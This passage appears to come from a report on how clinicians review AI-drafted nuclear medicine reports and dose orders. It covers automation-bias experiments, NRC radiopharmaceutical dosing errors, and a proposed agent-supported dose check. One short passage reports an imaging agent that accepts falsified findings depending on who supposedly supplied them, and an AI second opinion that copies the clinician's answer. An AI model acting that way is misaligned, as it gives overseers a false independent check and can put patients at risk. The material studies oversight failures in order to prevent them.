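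Median reading time fell from 15.0 to 13.3 minutes with the outlines, and independent auditors saw no significant change in report quality. Readers also felt more confident with the outlines, even on scans where the outlines were wrong, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review went well. One senior radiologist's second report omitted an ovarian cyst, which the outlines did not mark because they covered only lymphoma.

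These readers may have done better than they would at work. Two thirds of the scans contained an error, so anyone who noticed the first few errors had reason to distrust the remaining scans. Every reader had also already read each scan once without help. Frood and colleagues tested only outlines, and a wrong SUV or a fluent but false sentence might be harder to catch.

### Wrong suggestions in other fields

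The best-known experiment is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

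| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the higher figures come from mammograms where a correct suggestion probably helped the radiologists, not from radiologists working alone. Even so, the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

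Lesions that the AI misses have a similar effect. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without a commercial program. The errors were the program's own, but the team chose the scans so that half contained at least one false alarm. Readers with less than a year of neuroradiology experience were certain that the falsely marked spot was not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false alarms with the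 program, up from 9 without it. The very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the program.

The inexperienced readers also gained the most, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%. Two of the nine said that fear of legal trouble would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. This fear could affect even a physician who had recognized the AI's error.

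Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a much weaker program, which was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. They recruited 94 radiographers and students, who each judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the program, and then with its diagnosis and stated confidence. When the program was wrong, participants' accuracy fell from 62% to 58%, a drop that could be due to chance. Many participants used phones, and nothing was at stake in their decisions.

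Language models can mislead physicians in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and question such models. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original advice. About 70% of participants chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect among those who read it may have been larger. The training didn't prevent the effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

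*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested clinicians with a customized GPT-4's own output, without planted errors. Some clinicians answered written cases first and then saw the model's analysis. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total).

### How far these results carry over

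Critics of the experiments point out that the AI was often simulated, that it was wrong far more often than clinical software, and that no patient could be harmed. For agents in nuclear medicine, the objection about error rates is weaker than it seems.

| Study | Share of cases with wrong output | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Frood and colleagues, PET/CT | 67% | Planted by radiologists |
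| Kim and colleagues, brain arteries | 50% | Real program, selected scans |
| Trial in Pakistan, written cases | 50% for the exposed group | Planted in a language model's advice |
| Rainey and colleagues, X-rays | 43% | Real program |
| Seoul agent, lymph node status | 34% | Real agent, no reviewers tested |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammography | 30% | Simulated AI |

The Seoul agent's findings differed from the physicians' reports about as often as the simulated mammography AI was wrong. A department that used the agent for staging would work under conditions similar to the experiment's, at least in that respect.

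Better agents will make fewer errors, and the best guide to reviewing them is *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Eight pathologists read the same cases with and without a real AI program, four weeks apart. The program was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the program. Difficult cases produce errors from both people and software, so even a reviewer with no automation bias would have missed most of these errors.

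In 12 of the 93 cases, a pathologist who had been right alone switched to the wrong answer. That is about 0.2% of all readings, but at least 31% of the wrong outputs on which the pathologist had been right alone, since there were at most 39 of these (120 − 81).

A study in dermatology gives a similar figure. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an agent called CORA that searches guidelines and textbooks and answers with citations. In 48 of 736 decisions by 46 physicians, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of those 48 (35%). Lowering an agent's error rate therefore reduces the number of errors that reach the report, but it may not make reviewers much better at catching those that remain.

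Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, so whether the AI is real may matter less than the critics think.

The effect of the lack of consequences is harder to judge. A physician who will sign the report may look more carefully than a volunteer, or less carefully if 20 more scans are waiting. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists in routine practice who used AI to detect clots in the lung's arteries. Their disagreement with the AI dropped sharply, then levelled off, and the paper leaves open whether they had learned when to trust it or had stopped checking. Reviewers can also give the AI's opinion too little weight, as 227 radiologists did with chest X-rays in an experiment the paper cites.

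### How many wrong stagings would survive

Suppose a hospital runs the Seoul agent on 1,000 patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer, and the agent makes errors about distant metastases at the same rate as in its test. It would falsely report metastases in about 253 patients and miss them in about 82, so about 335 drafts would have the wrong stage. The reviewer miss rates in the table are assumptions taken from the experiments above, and nobody has measured them for this agent.

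| Assumed reviewer | False metastases left | Missed metastases left | Wrong stagings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks 11% of false findings and 7% of missed ones, as in the lymphoma reports | 28 | 6 | 34 |
| Overlooks 11% of false findings and 61% of missed ones, as in the eye-tracking study | 28 | 50 | 78 |
| Overlooks 55% of false findings, as the very experienced mammography readers did, and 61% of missed ones | 139 | 50 | 189 |

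Even the best of these reviewers would sign 34 wrong stagings in 1,000. To get below 10, a reviewer would have to catch 97% of the agent's errors, a higher share than readers caught in any of these experiments. A department that needs a rate that low should look for a better agent before trying to improve its reviewing.

In the middle row, missed metastases make up a quarter of the agent's errors but almost two thirds of those that remain after review. A reviewer who checks the draft's findings one by one could feel thorough and still produce this result.

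The table leaves out correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong. If that happened to 2% of the 665 correct drafts, it would add about 13 wrong stagings.

### Does a reviewer improve on the AI alone?

The harm that reviewers can do is part of a wider dispute over whether a physician and an AI together do better than either one alone. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies question whether they do. Hospitals usually assume they do, because they expect each to catch the other's mistakes.

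Much of the argument began with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a study in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial on patient care tasks in which GPT-4 improved physicians' scores, but they still did not outperform the model alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75% without AI and 82% to 85% with it. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

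Nuclear medicine has examples too, from single-task programs that read SPECT scans of blood flow in the heart. In *A deep learning-based automated diagnosis system for SPECT myocardial perfusion imaging*, cardiologists without special training in nuclear medicine were right 65% of the time alone and 80% with the program, while the program alone was right 88% of the time. Trained readers came closer to the program's performance in *Deep learning-enhanced nuclear medicine SPECT imaging applied to cardiac studies*, which reports a test on 240 patients. Measured by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the readers scored 0.747 alone and 0.779 with the program, and the program alone scored 0.793.

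Chanda and colleagues' counts show that expert review can make the final answers less accurate than the agent's own. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who saw its answers were right in 608 (82.6%). They were right in 31 decisions where CORA was wrong, but wrong in 67 where it was right, mostly because they kept their own mistaken first answer. They still did far better than the 70.8% they had achieved alone.

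The evidence for expert review comes from tasks in which the software makes many errors that a person can check quickly. Frood and colleagues' readers kept 80 of 88 planted errors from affecting their reports. Kim and colleagues chose scans so that the program raised a false alarm in half of them, and the very experienced readers who used it still reached a specificity of 94%. Sánchez suggests that review works better on these tasks than on diagnosis because checking takes less effort. A reader can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is plausible, though no trial has tested it directly.

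The written cases also favour the AI, because the text contains everything needed for the answer. In a hospital, some of that information is missing from the text, but the physician can ask the man whether he really weighs 48 kg, or learn that he fell last month and that the bright rib is a healing fracture.

Expert review clearly does more good than harm for today's PET agents. When an agent is wrong about distant metastases in a third of patients, a competent physician should correct far more errors than they introduce. If a future agent were wrong in one patient in 50, a reviewer who wrongly changed 3% of drafts would do more harm than good. A department would need to know both error rates before it could justify review on accuracy alone, though it might still want a physician to take responsibility for the result.

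### What helps a reviewer

**Linking statements to images or sources.** Developers offer this remedy most often, but the experiments are discouraging because links make people more willing to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA's answer was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. When CORA's answer was correct, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 34% if none did.

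Other explanations have done no better. Rainey and colleagues found that heatmaps lowered accuracy from 66% to 58% on X-rays that showed an injury or disease. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its misleading answers.

Linking each sentence to the PET and CT slice it describes is still worthwhile because it saves the reviewer from searching for the lesion, though it can't help with lesions the agent missed. The link should open the original images without the agent's arrows or comments, so that the reviewer judges the uptake independently of the agent's interpretation.

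**Reading before seeing the draft.** A physician who writes down the stage first forms an initial opinion without the draft's influence, but the draft can still change the final one. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first and still gave up many right answers. When Everett and colleagues compared the two orders, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI in that trial was usually right, however, and answering first might look better with an agent that is often wrong.

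The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first and 48% of the time when it had already received the clinician's answer. An agent that gives a second opinion should therefore not have access to the first one.

A definite advantage of reading the scan before seeing the agent's draft is that it leaves a record of the clinician's own judgment. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends storing the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting how often clinicians change a right decision to a wrong one as well as how often they correct a mistake. Without the first decision, a department can't tell whether a reviewer agrees with the draft or has stopped checking. For a PET/CT scan, a short note of the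 suspicious sites and the stage would be enough to record that decision.

**Showing the agent's uncertainty** could direct reviewers' attention to the drafts that need it most, provided that the stated confidence is higher when the agent is more likely to be right. In the heart SPECT study with non-specialist cardiologists, the program was right on 94% of the images it was most certain about (62% of the total), but on only 62% of those it was least certain about (16% of the total). A department could give the least certain images to its most experienced reader. But Rainey and colleagues' program gave 99.3% confidence to one of its wrong diagnoses. Before relying on an agent's confidence, a hospital should check on its own past scans whether high-confidence findings are right more often. It should not rely on a percentage that a language model simply writes into its answer.

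Breast screening has the strongest evidence on combining readers with AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez's review, AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI. No PET agent has been tested in a comparable trial.

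A second physician should catch some errors that the first one missed, though probably fewer than if their mistakes were independent. Two independent reviewers who each overlooked 10% of errors would both miss only 1%, but the lung pathology results suggest that reviewers' mistakes would overlap, because the same cases are hard for everyone. Readers also disagree when no AI is involved. In *PSMA PET Imaging for Prostate Cancer Recurrence After Minimally Invasive Focal Therapy*, three readers disagreed on 31 of 112 scans, so the department would need a rule for settling disputes. Given the cost, it makes sense to reserve the second reader for drafts that would change treatment, such as a first report of distant metastases.

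Using another agent as the second reader is cheaper, but agents can accept bad advice too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) showed an imaging agent false findings after it had stated its own position. Whether the agent accepted the findings depended partly on who had supposedly supplied them. The second agent should read the scan without seeing the first agent's draft, and ideally use a different outlining tool.

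**Planted test errors.** Researchers have planted errors to measure automation bias, but the experiments above don't show whether regular tests make reviewers more careful. Regular tests would at least replace the assumed miss rates in the staging table with measured ones. The department should plant the errors in copies of old scans, because a false metastasis in a current patient's draft could end up in the signed report. The tests should include missing lesions and wrong weights as well as false findings. They also need to be fairly large, because by the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors could still be missing 15% of errors overall.

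**Limits on workload.** *ESR Essentials*, guidance for European radiologists, warns that heavy workloads, time pressure and complex tasks increase automation bias, especially among inexperienced readers. None of the experiments above varied the workload, so they can't be used to set a daily limit on scans.

The larger risk may come from how a hospital uses the time AI saves. Frood and colleagues calculate that a senior radiologist who reads 672 scans a year could read another 134 if AI made reading 20% more productive. Their readers saved a median of 1.7 minutes per scan. A department could instead use those minutes to search the whole scan with the agent's findings hidden, the part of the review readers seem most likely to skip.

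## Checking the dose before injection, and when the check fails

Staff can still find a mistake in a scan report before treatment starts, but they have to find a wrong dose before the injection, when they compare the syringe or vial with the order. Most of what is known about failures of this check comes from American hospitals' reports of human error. None of the cases below mentions AI, but they are relevant because a department that lets an agent prepare orders would rely on the same check to catch the agent's errors.

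### What counts as a medical event

Under section 35.3045 of the NRC's rules, US hospitals must report a large dosing error to the NRC or their state as a medical event. An error in a drug therapy qualifies if the activity given differs from the prescribed dosage by at least 20% or falls outside a prescribed range, and the radiation dose differs from the intended one by more than 0.05 sievert (Sv) to the whole body or 0.5 Sv to an organ or the skin. The sievert weights absorbed dose by how harmful the type of radiation is, and for lutetium 1 Sv equals 1 Gy. If staff give the wrong drug, treat the wrong patient or use the wrong route, the 20% condition doesn't apply, and the hospital must report any dose above those limits.

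An injection can therefore be clearly wrong and go unreported. In the failure analysis, the lutetium vial delayed by two days had 19% too little activity, which would not count as a medical event.

Most medical events don't injure anyone. The NRC collects reports of them mainly to find causes and warn other hospitals, according to *Recent Medical Events Involving Administration of Therapeutic Radiopharmaceuticals* (Information Notice 2024-04; NRC, 2024).

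### What hospitals have reported

The notice covers 29 events with therapeutic radiopharmaceuticals from October 2020 to September 2023. In eight of them, staff did not confirm the prescribed activity before giving the drug. In many of these, the physician had reduced the dose because of laboratory results, but the patient received the standard 7.4 GBq (200 mCi). The other main causes the NRC identified were incorrect setup or technique and a lack of training before a department first used a drug.

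Seven more events followed in fiscal 2024. *Status of Medical Events FY 2024* (DiMarco, 2025) describes each of them for the NRC's advisory committee on medical isotopes. The percentages are calculated from the reported activities.

| Drug | Prescribed | Given | Difference | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutetium-177 | 100 mCi | 200 mCi | +100% | The directive did not include a signed reduction |
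| Lutetium-177 | 150 mCi | 200 mCi | +33% | Staff did not review the directive or pause to check it |
| Lutetium-177 | 200 mCi | 149.7 mCi | −25% | A new infusion set left activity in the vial |
| Iodine-131 | 100 mCi | 160 mCi | +60% | A technologist misread the physician's handwriting |
| Iodine-131 | 100 mCi | 4 mCi | −96% | The patient received only the diagnostic capsule |
| Radium-223 | 89.2 µCi | 45.5 µCi | −49% | A physicist used an outdated formula |
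| Radium-223 | 91.2 µCi | 72.5 µCi | −21% | The same error with the same patient, in a separate dose a month apart |

Later cases look similar to earlier ones. NRC's draft *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, which covers only the most serious events of fiscal 2025, includes a patient in Nebraska who received the wrong drug. In April 2026 a patient in Wisconsin received a full dose of Pluvicto instead of a reduced one, 20 months after the notice had warned hospitals about that mistake. The advisory committee endorsed a newer review of medical events the same month, according to NRC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on the Medical Uses of Isotopes* (2026). Departments should consult that review for later counts.

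### Why the counts give no error rate

DiMarco's yearly totals for drug therapies are 9 in fiscal 2019, 2 in 2020, 10 in 2021, 10 in 2022, 11 in 2023 and 7 in 2024. The totals for 2021 to 2023 add up to 31, two more than in the notice. The fall from 11 to 7 may not reflect an improvement, because numbers this small often differ by four by chance.

Calculating the rate also requires the number of treatments, which the NRC does not give. If hospitals had given 10,000 of these treatments in 2023 and 20,000 in 2024, the rate would have fallen from one event in 909 treatments to one in 2,857. With 20,000 treatments in 2023 and 10,000 in 2024, it would have risen from one in 1,818 to one in 1,429. The NRC attributes the earlier increase partly to growing use of these drugs.

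The same gap exists for yttrium-90 microspheres, tiny radioactive beads for treating liver tumours, which cause most medical events. In 2023 the advisory committee recommended that NRC staff ask the manufacturers how many treatments take place each year. By April 2025 the staff had figures for vials shipped (NRC, *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on the Medical Uses of Isotopes*, 2025), but the committee was preparing to ask again.

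The number of events is also uncertain, because hospitals can report only what they notice. In one microsphere case from fiscal 2024, the hospital didn't discover a 20% overdose until a quarterly review a month later. According to *Overview of ACMUI Activities* (Jadvar, 2026), the committee has complained that gaps in the reports limit what it can conclude, and it supports a standard reporting form.

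For a department planning its own checks, the most important missing figure is how many errors staff catch. If a technologist notices the wrong vial and fetches the right one, no medical event occurs and no report reaches the NRC. A department therefore can't get the detectability score in the failure analysis from the reports, but they do show which mistakes get past a check, and often why.

### What staff compare the dose with

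The Wisconsin patient was having the last of six Pluvicto injections. The first five had been 200 mCi each, but the directive reduced the sixth to 160 mCi. Staff gave 199.4 mCi, 25% too much, according to NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 14, 2026* (2026). They found the error when they reviewed the directive after the injection. The referring physician expects no harm. At the average kidney dose in VISION, the extra 1.46 GBq would add about 0.6 Gy to the kidneys.

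The Wisconsin error is almost the same as the missed reduction in the failure analysis, except that in Wisconsin the order was right. Comparing 199.4 mCi with the directive would have exposed the error at once, but anyone who compared it with the usual 200 would have thought the dose nearly perfect. Similar mistakes had happened before. *Status of Medical Events FY 2023* (DiMarco, 2024) reports that in fiscal 2023 a technologist gave 206.7 mCi to a patient whose directive specified 160.

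Even comparing the dose with the directive would not have caught the error in event 240075, from fiscal 2024. The directive specified 200 mCi of a lutetium drug. An oncologist then signed a plan to reduce the dose to 100 mCi, but nobody updated the directive, and the patient received 200 mCi. DiMarco lists several causes: some employees had no access to the patient's electronic record, the hospital had no way to order a reduced dose, and the infusion nurse and the nuclear medicine staff did not both sign off on the dose.

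The check has a different weakness with radium-223 (Xofigo), a treatment for prostate cancer that has spread to bone. Physicians prescribe it by body weight, so no usual amount would make an error stand out. In the two radium-223 events, both numbered 240289, a medical physicist adjusted the dose with an outdated, incorrect formula instead of following the hospital's procedure, which was to measure the activity in the dose calibrator and then give the dose. The patient received about half the prescribed activity in one injection and four fifths in the other.

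| Activity given | Compared with the usual amount | Compared with the directive | Compared with the latest signed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: 199.4 mCi | Matches 200 mCi | 25% above 160 mCi | 25% above 160 mCi |
| Event 240075: 200 mCi | Matches 200 mCi | Matches 200 mCi | Twice the 100 mCi |
| Event 240289, larger error: 45.5 µCi | No usual amount | 49% below 89.2 µCi | 49% below 89.2 µCi |

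The radium comparison works only if somebody measures the dose about to go into the patient, and that measurement can be wrong. A dose calibrator needs a different setting for each type of radioactive atom, because each emits different radiation. Suppose a wrong setting makes the calibrator read 20% low. A syringe with the full 7.4 GBq of lutetium would then read 5.9 GBq, the reduced Pluvicto dose, and would match a directive for 5.9 GBq. Measuring again on the same calibrator would give the same reading. The supplier's stated activity, corrected for decay, would reveal the error because it comes from a different instrument.

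A check adds protection only to the extent that it draws on a different source from the thing it checks. A second technologist may catch the first one's misreading of the directive, but if the directive is out of date, both will read it correctly and approve the wrong dose. In event 240075, a second signature could have helped only if the second person had seen a different record, for example if the nurse had seen the oncologist's plan and the technologist had not.

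The notice includes one more radium case, in which the vial's label was the misleading source. A patient was due to receive 3.47 MBq but had low blood pressure on the day, so the hospital cancelled. A month later, staff gave the patient the original vial. Radium-223 has a half-life of 11.4 days, so after four weeks the vial held:

3.47 × 2^(−28/11.4) = 0.63 MBq

That matches the 0.63 MBq in the notice, which is evidently what the patient received, although the notice calls it the "underdosage". The patient got 18% of the prescribed activity. The drug, the patient and the number on the label could all have been correct, and only a new measurement or a decay calculation would have shown the problem.

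### Right number, wrong drug

Comparing activities does not reveal a swap when two patients should receive the same activity of different drugs. Pluvicto and Lutathera, a treatment for neuroendocrine tumours, both carry lutetium-177 and have a standard dose of 200 mCi. One hospital treated two patients on the same day, one with each drug, and swapped the vials. The shipping containers had similar colours, and DiMarco attributes the error to complacency and lack of training. A dose calibrator could not have distinguished the drugs, because it detects radiation from the lutetium, not the molecule attached to it. The hospital now schedules the two treatments on different days and has two people verify each dose.

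In another fiscal 2023 event, a patient who should have received commercial lutetium dotatate (the drug in Lutathera) was given a version of the same molecule meant for a clinical trial, with the correct activity and route. Software that matched the words "Lu-177 dotatate, 200 mCi" would have accepted it, because the two versions would differ only in product code or lot number.

The Nebraska error was easier to catch, since any comparison with the directive would have shown it. In August 2025 a technologist picked up a dose of radium-223 stored in the same area as the patient's Pluvicto and assumed it was the right one. The directive called for 7.4 GBq, but the patient received 5.77 MBq, almost 1,300 times less. Radium-223 emits alpha particles, which do far more damage per decay than Pluvicto's beta particles, so even this small activity delivered an estimated 6.65 Gy to the red bone marrow.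 Follow-up found no marrow suppression, and the patient later had the intended treatment. Hospital rules required staff to pause and confirm the dose, but they did not confirm it. The NRC reports that the authorized user and the technologist must now both verify the drug and the activity and sign a form.

### Units, and documents that contradict themselves

Unit conversions are easy to get wrong, even in the NRC's own notice. It gives the dose of the patient with low blood pressure as 3.47 MBq, or 27.1 µCi, but 3.47 MBq is 94 µCi. A department that prepared 27.1 µCi would give 29% of the intended dose.

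The fiscal 2023 slides contain more such errors in lutetium cases. They equate 7.4 GBq with 25 mCi in one case and 100 mCi in another (the correct figure is 200 mCi), and they give 3.92 GBq as 106 microcuries instead of millicuries. These errors are in reports, and no patient received a dose because of them. But an agent that looks up past cases or guidance would read the same documents. An ordinary program should convert every activity itself and stop if the figures in the two units don't match.

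The notice would be an unsafe source for doses even if its units were correct. According to the notice, the labels of both lutetium drugs recommend a reduction to 3.7 GBq, but the only reduced dose on the current Pluvicto label is 5.9 GBq. An agent that relied on the notice could propose too little Pluvicto and cite the NRC as its source.

Software should not settle such a conflict by itself. The only safe response is to stop and ask the physician. In Wisconsin, the directive was right and the usual dose was wrong, but in fiscal 2023 a physician mistakenly wrote "20 µCi" of iodine-131 on a directive instead of 20 mCi. Staff gave 21.1 mCi, which was what the physician had intended. An agent that always adjusted the dose to fit the directive would have prepared a thousandth of the intended dose.

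### What a time out could prevent

A time out is a pause immediately before treatment in which the staff confirm the patient, the drug and the activity together. In the advisory committee's view, a time out might have prevented 5 of 10 drug therapy events in 2021, 3 of 10 in 2022 and 10 of 11 in 2023 (Harvey, 2024, *ACMUI's Review and Analysis of Reported Medical Events from Fiscal Years 2021-2023*).

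The last figure looks too high. It includes eight events that the committee classed as a wrong dose, but DiMarco's descriptions of the 2023 cases show that six of them were leaks or activity left behind in the tubing. Harvey's suggested time out covers two patient identifiers, the procedure, the drug, the activity, and a second check of the calculated dosage against the directive, none of which would reveal a loose connection. A time out could plausibly have stopped four of the 11 events, or five with the microcurie directive. These are judgments from short case descriptions, and the committee did not compare hospitals that use time outs with hospitals that don't.

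A time out could cover more than the syringe. During one Lutathera treatment, a clamp on the line kept the patient from receiving the amino acids that protect the kidneys. A technologist noticed after about 20 minutes, and the hospital estimated a kidney dose of 7.4 Sv instead of 4.9 Sv. Checking the activity in the vial would not have revealed the clamp. In another case, a patient mentioned having had an octreotide injection the day before. Patients must stop that drug before Lutathera, so the authorized user halted the infusion, and the patient received less than prescribed. If staff had asked about octreotide during a time out, they could have postponed the treatment.

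Time outs also work only if staff do them. The pause was mandatory in Nebraska, and DiMarco lists the missing time out as a cause in one of the 2024 lutetium cases. Hospitals usually respond with training or a revised procedure. At the advisory committee's April 2025 meeting, Zoubir Ouhib, a physicist on the committee, asked how anyone knows that such measures are carried out and are adequate. NRC staff answered that inspectors review them, with help from consultants if necessary. Inspectors can establish whether a hospital has changed its procedure, but measuring whether the change works would again require knowing how many errors staff catch.

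### A check that an agent could support

An agent could do some of this work well, especially searching records that busy staff may not open. The design below is a proposal based on the cases above, and nobody has tested any of the agents described earlier in such a check. The example is again the man whose physician has reduced his Pluvicto dose to 5.9 GBq.

1. **Current laboratory results.** The day before treatment, the agent collects the man's blood results with their dates and flags any that are missing, more than five days old, or low enough to require a smaller dose or a delay. Staff weigh him again, so that the kidney calculation does not depend on an old typing error.
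2. **Latest signed order.** The agent searches the whole record, including the oncology notes, for any change to the dose signed after the directive. If it finds one, it shows both documents to the authorized user, who either signs a new directive or confirms the old one.
3. **Decay-corrected measurement.** On the day, the dose calibrator sends its reading, the time and its radionuclide setting directly to an ordinary program with no language model. The program compares the syringe with the directive, and the full vial with the supplier's stated activity.
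4. **Label scan.** Staff scan the man's wristband and the label on the vial. The program checks the patient, the product code and the lot number against the order, and staff transfer the patient's identity to the syringe with a printed label.
5. **Time out.** The man states his name and date of birth. The authorized user states the intended activity before looking at the screen, and the technologist then reads out the measured one.
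6. **Hard stop.** The system does not release the dose for injection until every comparison agrees. Staff can't dismiss the warning with a click. An override requires the authorized user and a second named person, who record the reason.

The program also needs a tolerance, which should be tighter than the 20% reporting threshold. At 20%, the program would accept 4.7 to 7.1 GBq for an order of 5.9 GBq, and 5.9 to 8.9 GBq for an order of 7.4 GBq, so a syringe with 6.5 GBq would pass for either order. At 10%, the ranges are 5.3 to 6.5 GBq and 6.7 to 8.1 GBq, which do not overlap.

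| Case | What would catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin: full dose instead of 160 mCi | Comparing the measurement with the directive | Two people override the stop because 200 mCi looks normal |
| Event 240075: reduction missing from the directive | Searching for a later signed order | The agent has no access to the oncologist's plan, or the physician made the change by phone |
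| Event 240289: outdated radium formula | Measuring the final syringe | Someone adjusts the syringe after the measurement |
| Radium vial a month old | A new measurement | Staff type in the number from the label |
| Swapped lutetium vials | Scanning the label | The pharmacy put the wrong label on the vial |
| Nebraska: radium instead of lutetium | Scanning the label or measuring the activity | Staff bypass the system, as they did the time out |
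| Leaking tubing | Nothing before the injection | The leak starts after the last check |

The order search needs the widest access to records. It is also the only step that benefits much from a language model, because a physician might write "give half next time" in a free-text note. The other steps compare numbers and codes, and a fixed program does this more predictably. To catch leaks, staff still have to watch the line and measure what remains in the vial, tubing and syringe. In one 2024 case, readings from a radiation meter beside the vial suggested that the patient had received the dose, but a measurement afterwards showed 43.7 mCi left over.

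### How an agent that fills in the usual dose could make matters worse

Suppose an agent had prepared the directive in Wisconsin. It would have found five earlier directives for 200 mCi and a label with a standard dose of 200 mCi. If it had filled in 200 mCi and the authorized user had signed, the directive would have matched the supplier order, the vial and the calibrator reading, so the comparison that could have caught the real error would have passed. Copying the usual dose into the directive would have removed the only independent source, making the case like event 240075.

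Such an error might not count as a medical event, because the threshold is based on how far the dose departs from what the physician prescribed. In event 240075, there was a signed reduction to compare with the dose. But if a physician intends to reduce the dose and signs the agent's form before making the change, there may be no written record of that intention. A hospital could then introduce an agent, see fewer medical events, and take this as proof of safety when the errors had only moved into the directives.

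The suggested safeguard of showing the previous dose beside the box on the order form would not have been enough here, because the previous dose was also 200 mCi and would have made the mistake look correct. The form should show the blood results and side effects since the last injection and leave the activity blank, so that the authorized user types the number and the reason for it. The agent should compare the number with the record only after that, which also limits automation bias.

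The agent should also take no part in the time out. If it wrote the directive and filled in the checklist from that directive, two people could read the same wrong number aloud to each other. It is safer to let the agent stop an injection but never clear one. If the agent doesn't flag a problem, that shouldn't count as a completed check, since it may have failed to open a file.

If an agent stops too many injections, staff might start to override its alarms out of habit. Suppose 1,000 treatments include two missed reductions, and the agent finds both but also reports a false conflict in 5% of the other treatments. Staff would see about 52 alarms, only two of them real. A false alarm on the day of treatment can also waste the vial if it delays the injection. The record search should therefore run the day before, while there is still time to phone the oncologist, and again on the morning of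 treatment for anything signed overnight.

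## Running the agent silently, then in a supervised pilot

A test on past patients uses files exported from an archive, and no physician acts on the result, so it can't show how the agent handles new scans as they arrive or what physicians do with its drafts. To find out, a hospital can first run the agent on current patients with its output hidden (a silent evaluation), then let a few physicians use the output under close supervision (a supervised pilot).

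Muneer and colleagues recommend running the agent silently first, then in a supervised pilot, and finally studying its clinical impact. The table applies this sequence to an agent that drafts PSMA PET/CT reports. The blocking conditions are a proposal.

| Stage | Question | Who sees the output | What to measure | What blocks the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External test on past patients | Is the agent accurate on this hospital's scans? | Test team | Errors, failed runs, refusals | Error rates above limits set beforehand |
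| Silent evaluation | Does it still work on live data? | Test team, but not the treating staff | The same, plus missing data and delays | A drop in accuracy or an unexplained failure |
| Supervised pilot | Do physicians who use it sign good reports in reasonable time? | A few trained physicians, who approve every output | Errors in signed reports, corrections, reading time | More wrong reports than without the agent, or no time saved |
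| Clinical-impact study | Do patients benefit? | Physicians in the group with the agent | Treatment decisions, outcomes, costs | No benefit, or harm |

Few products get that far. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

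### What the guidelines require

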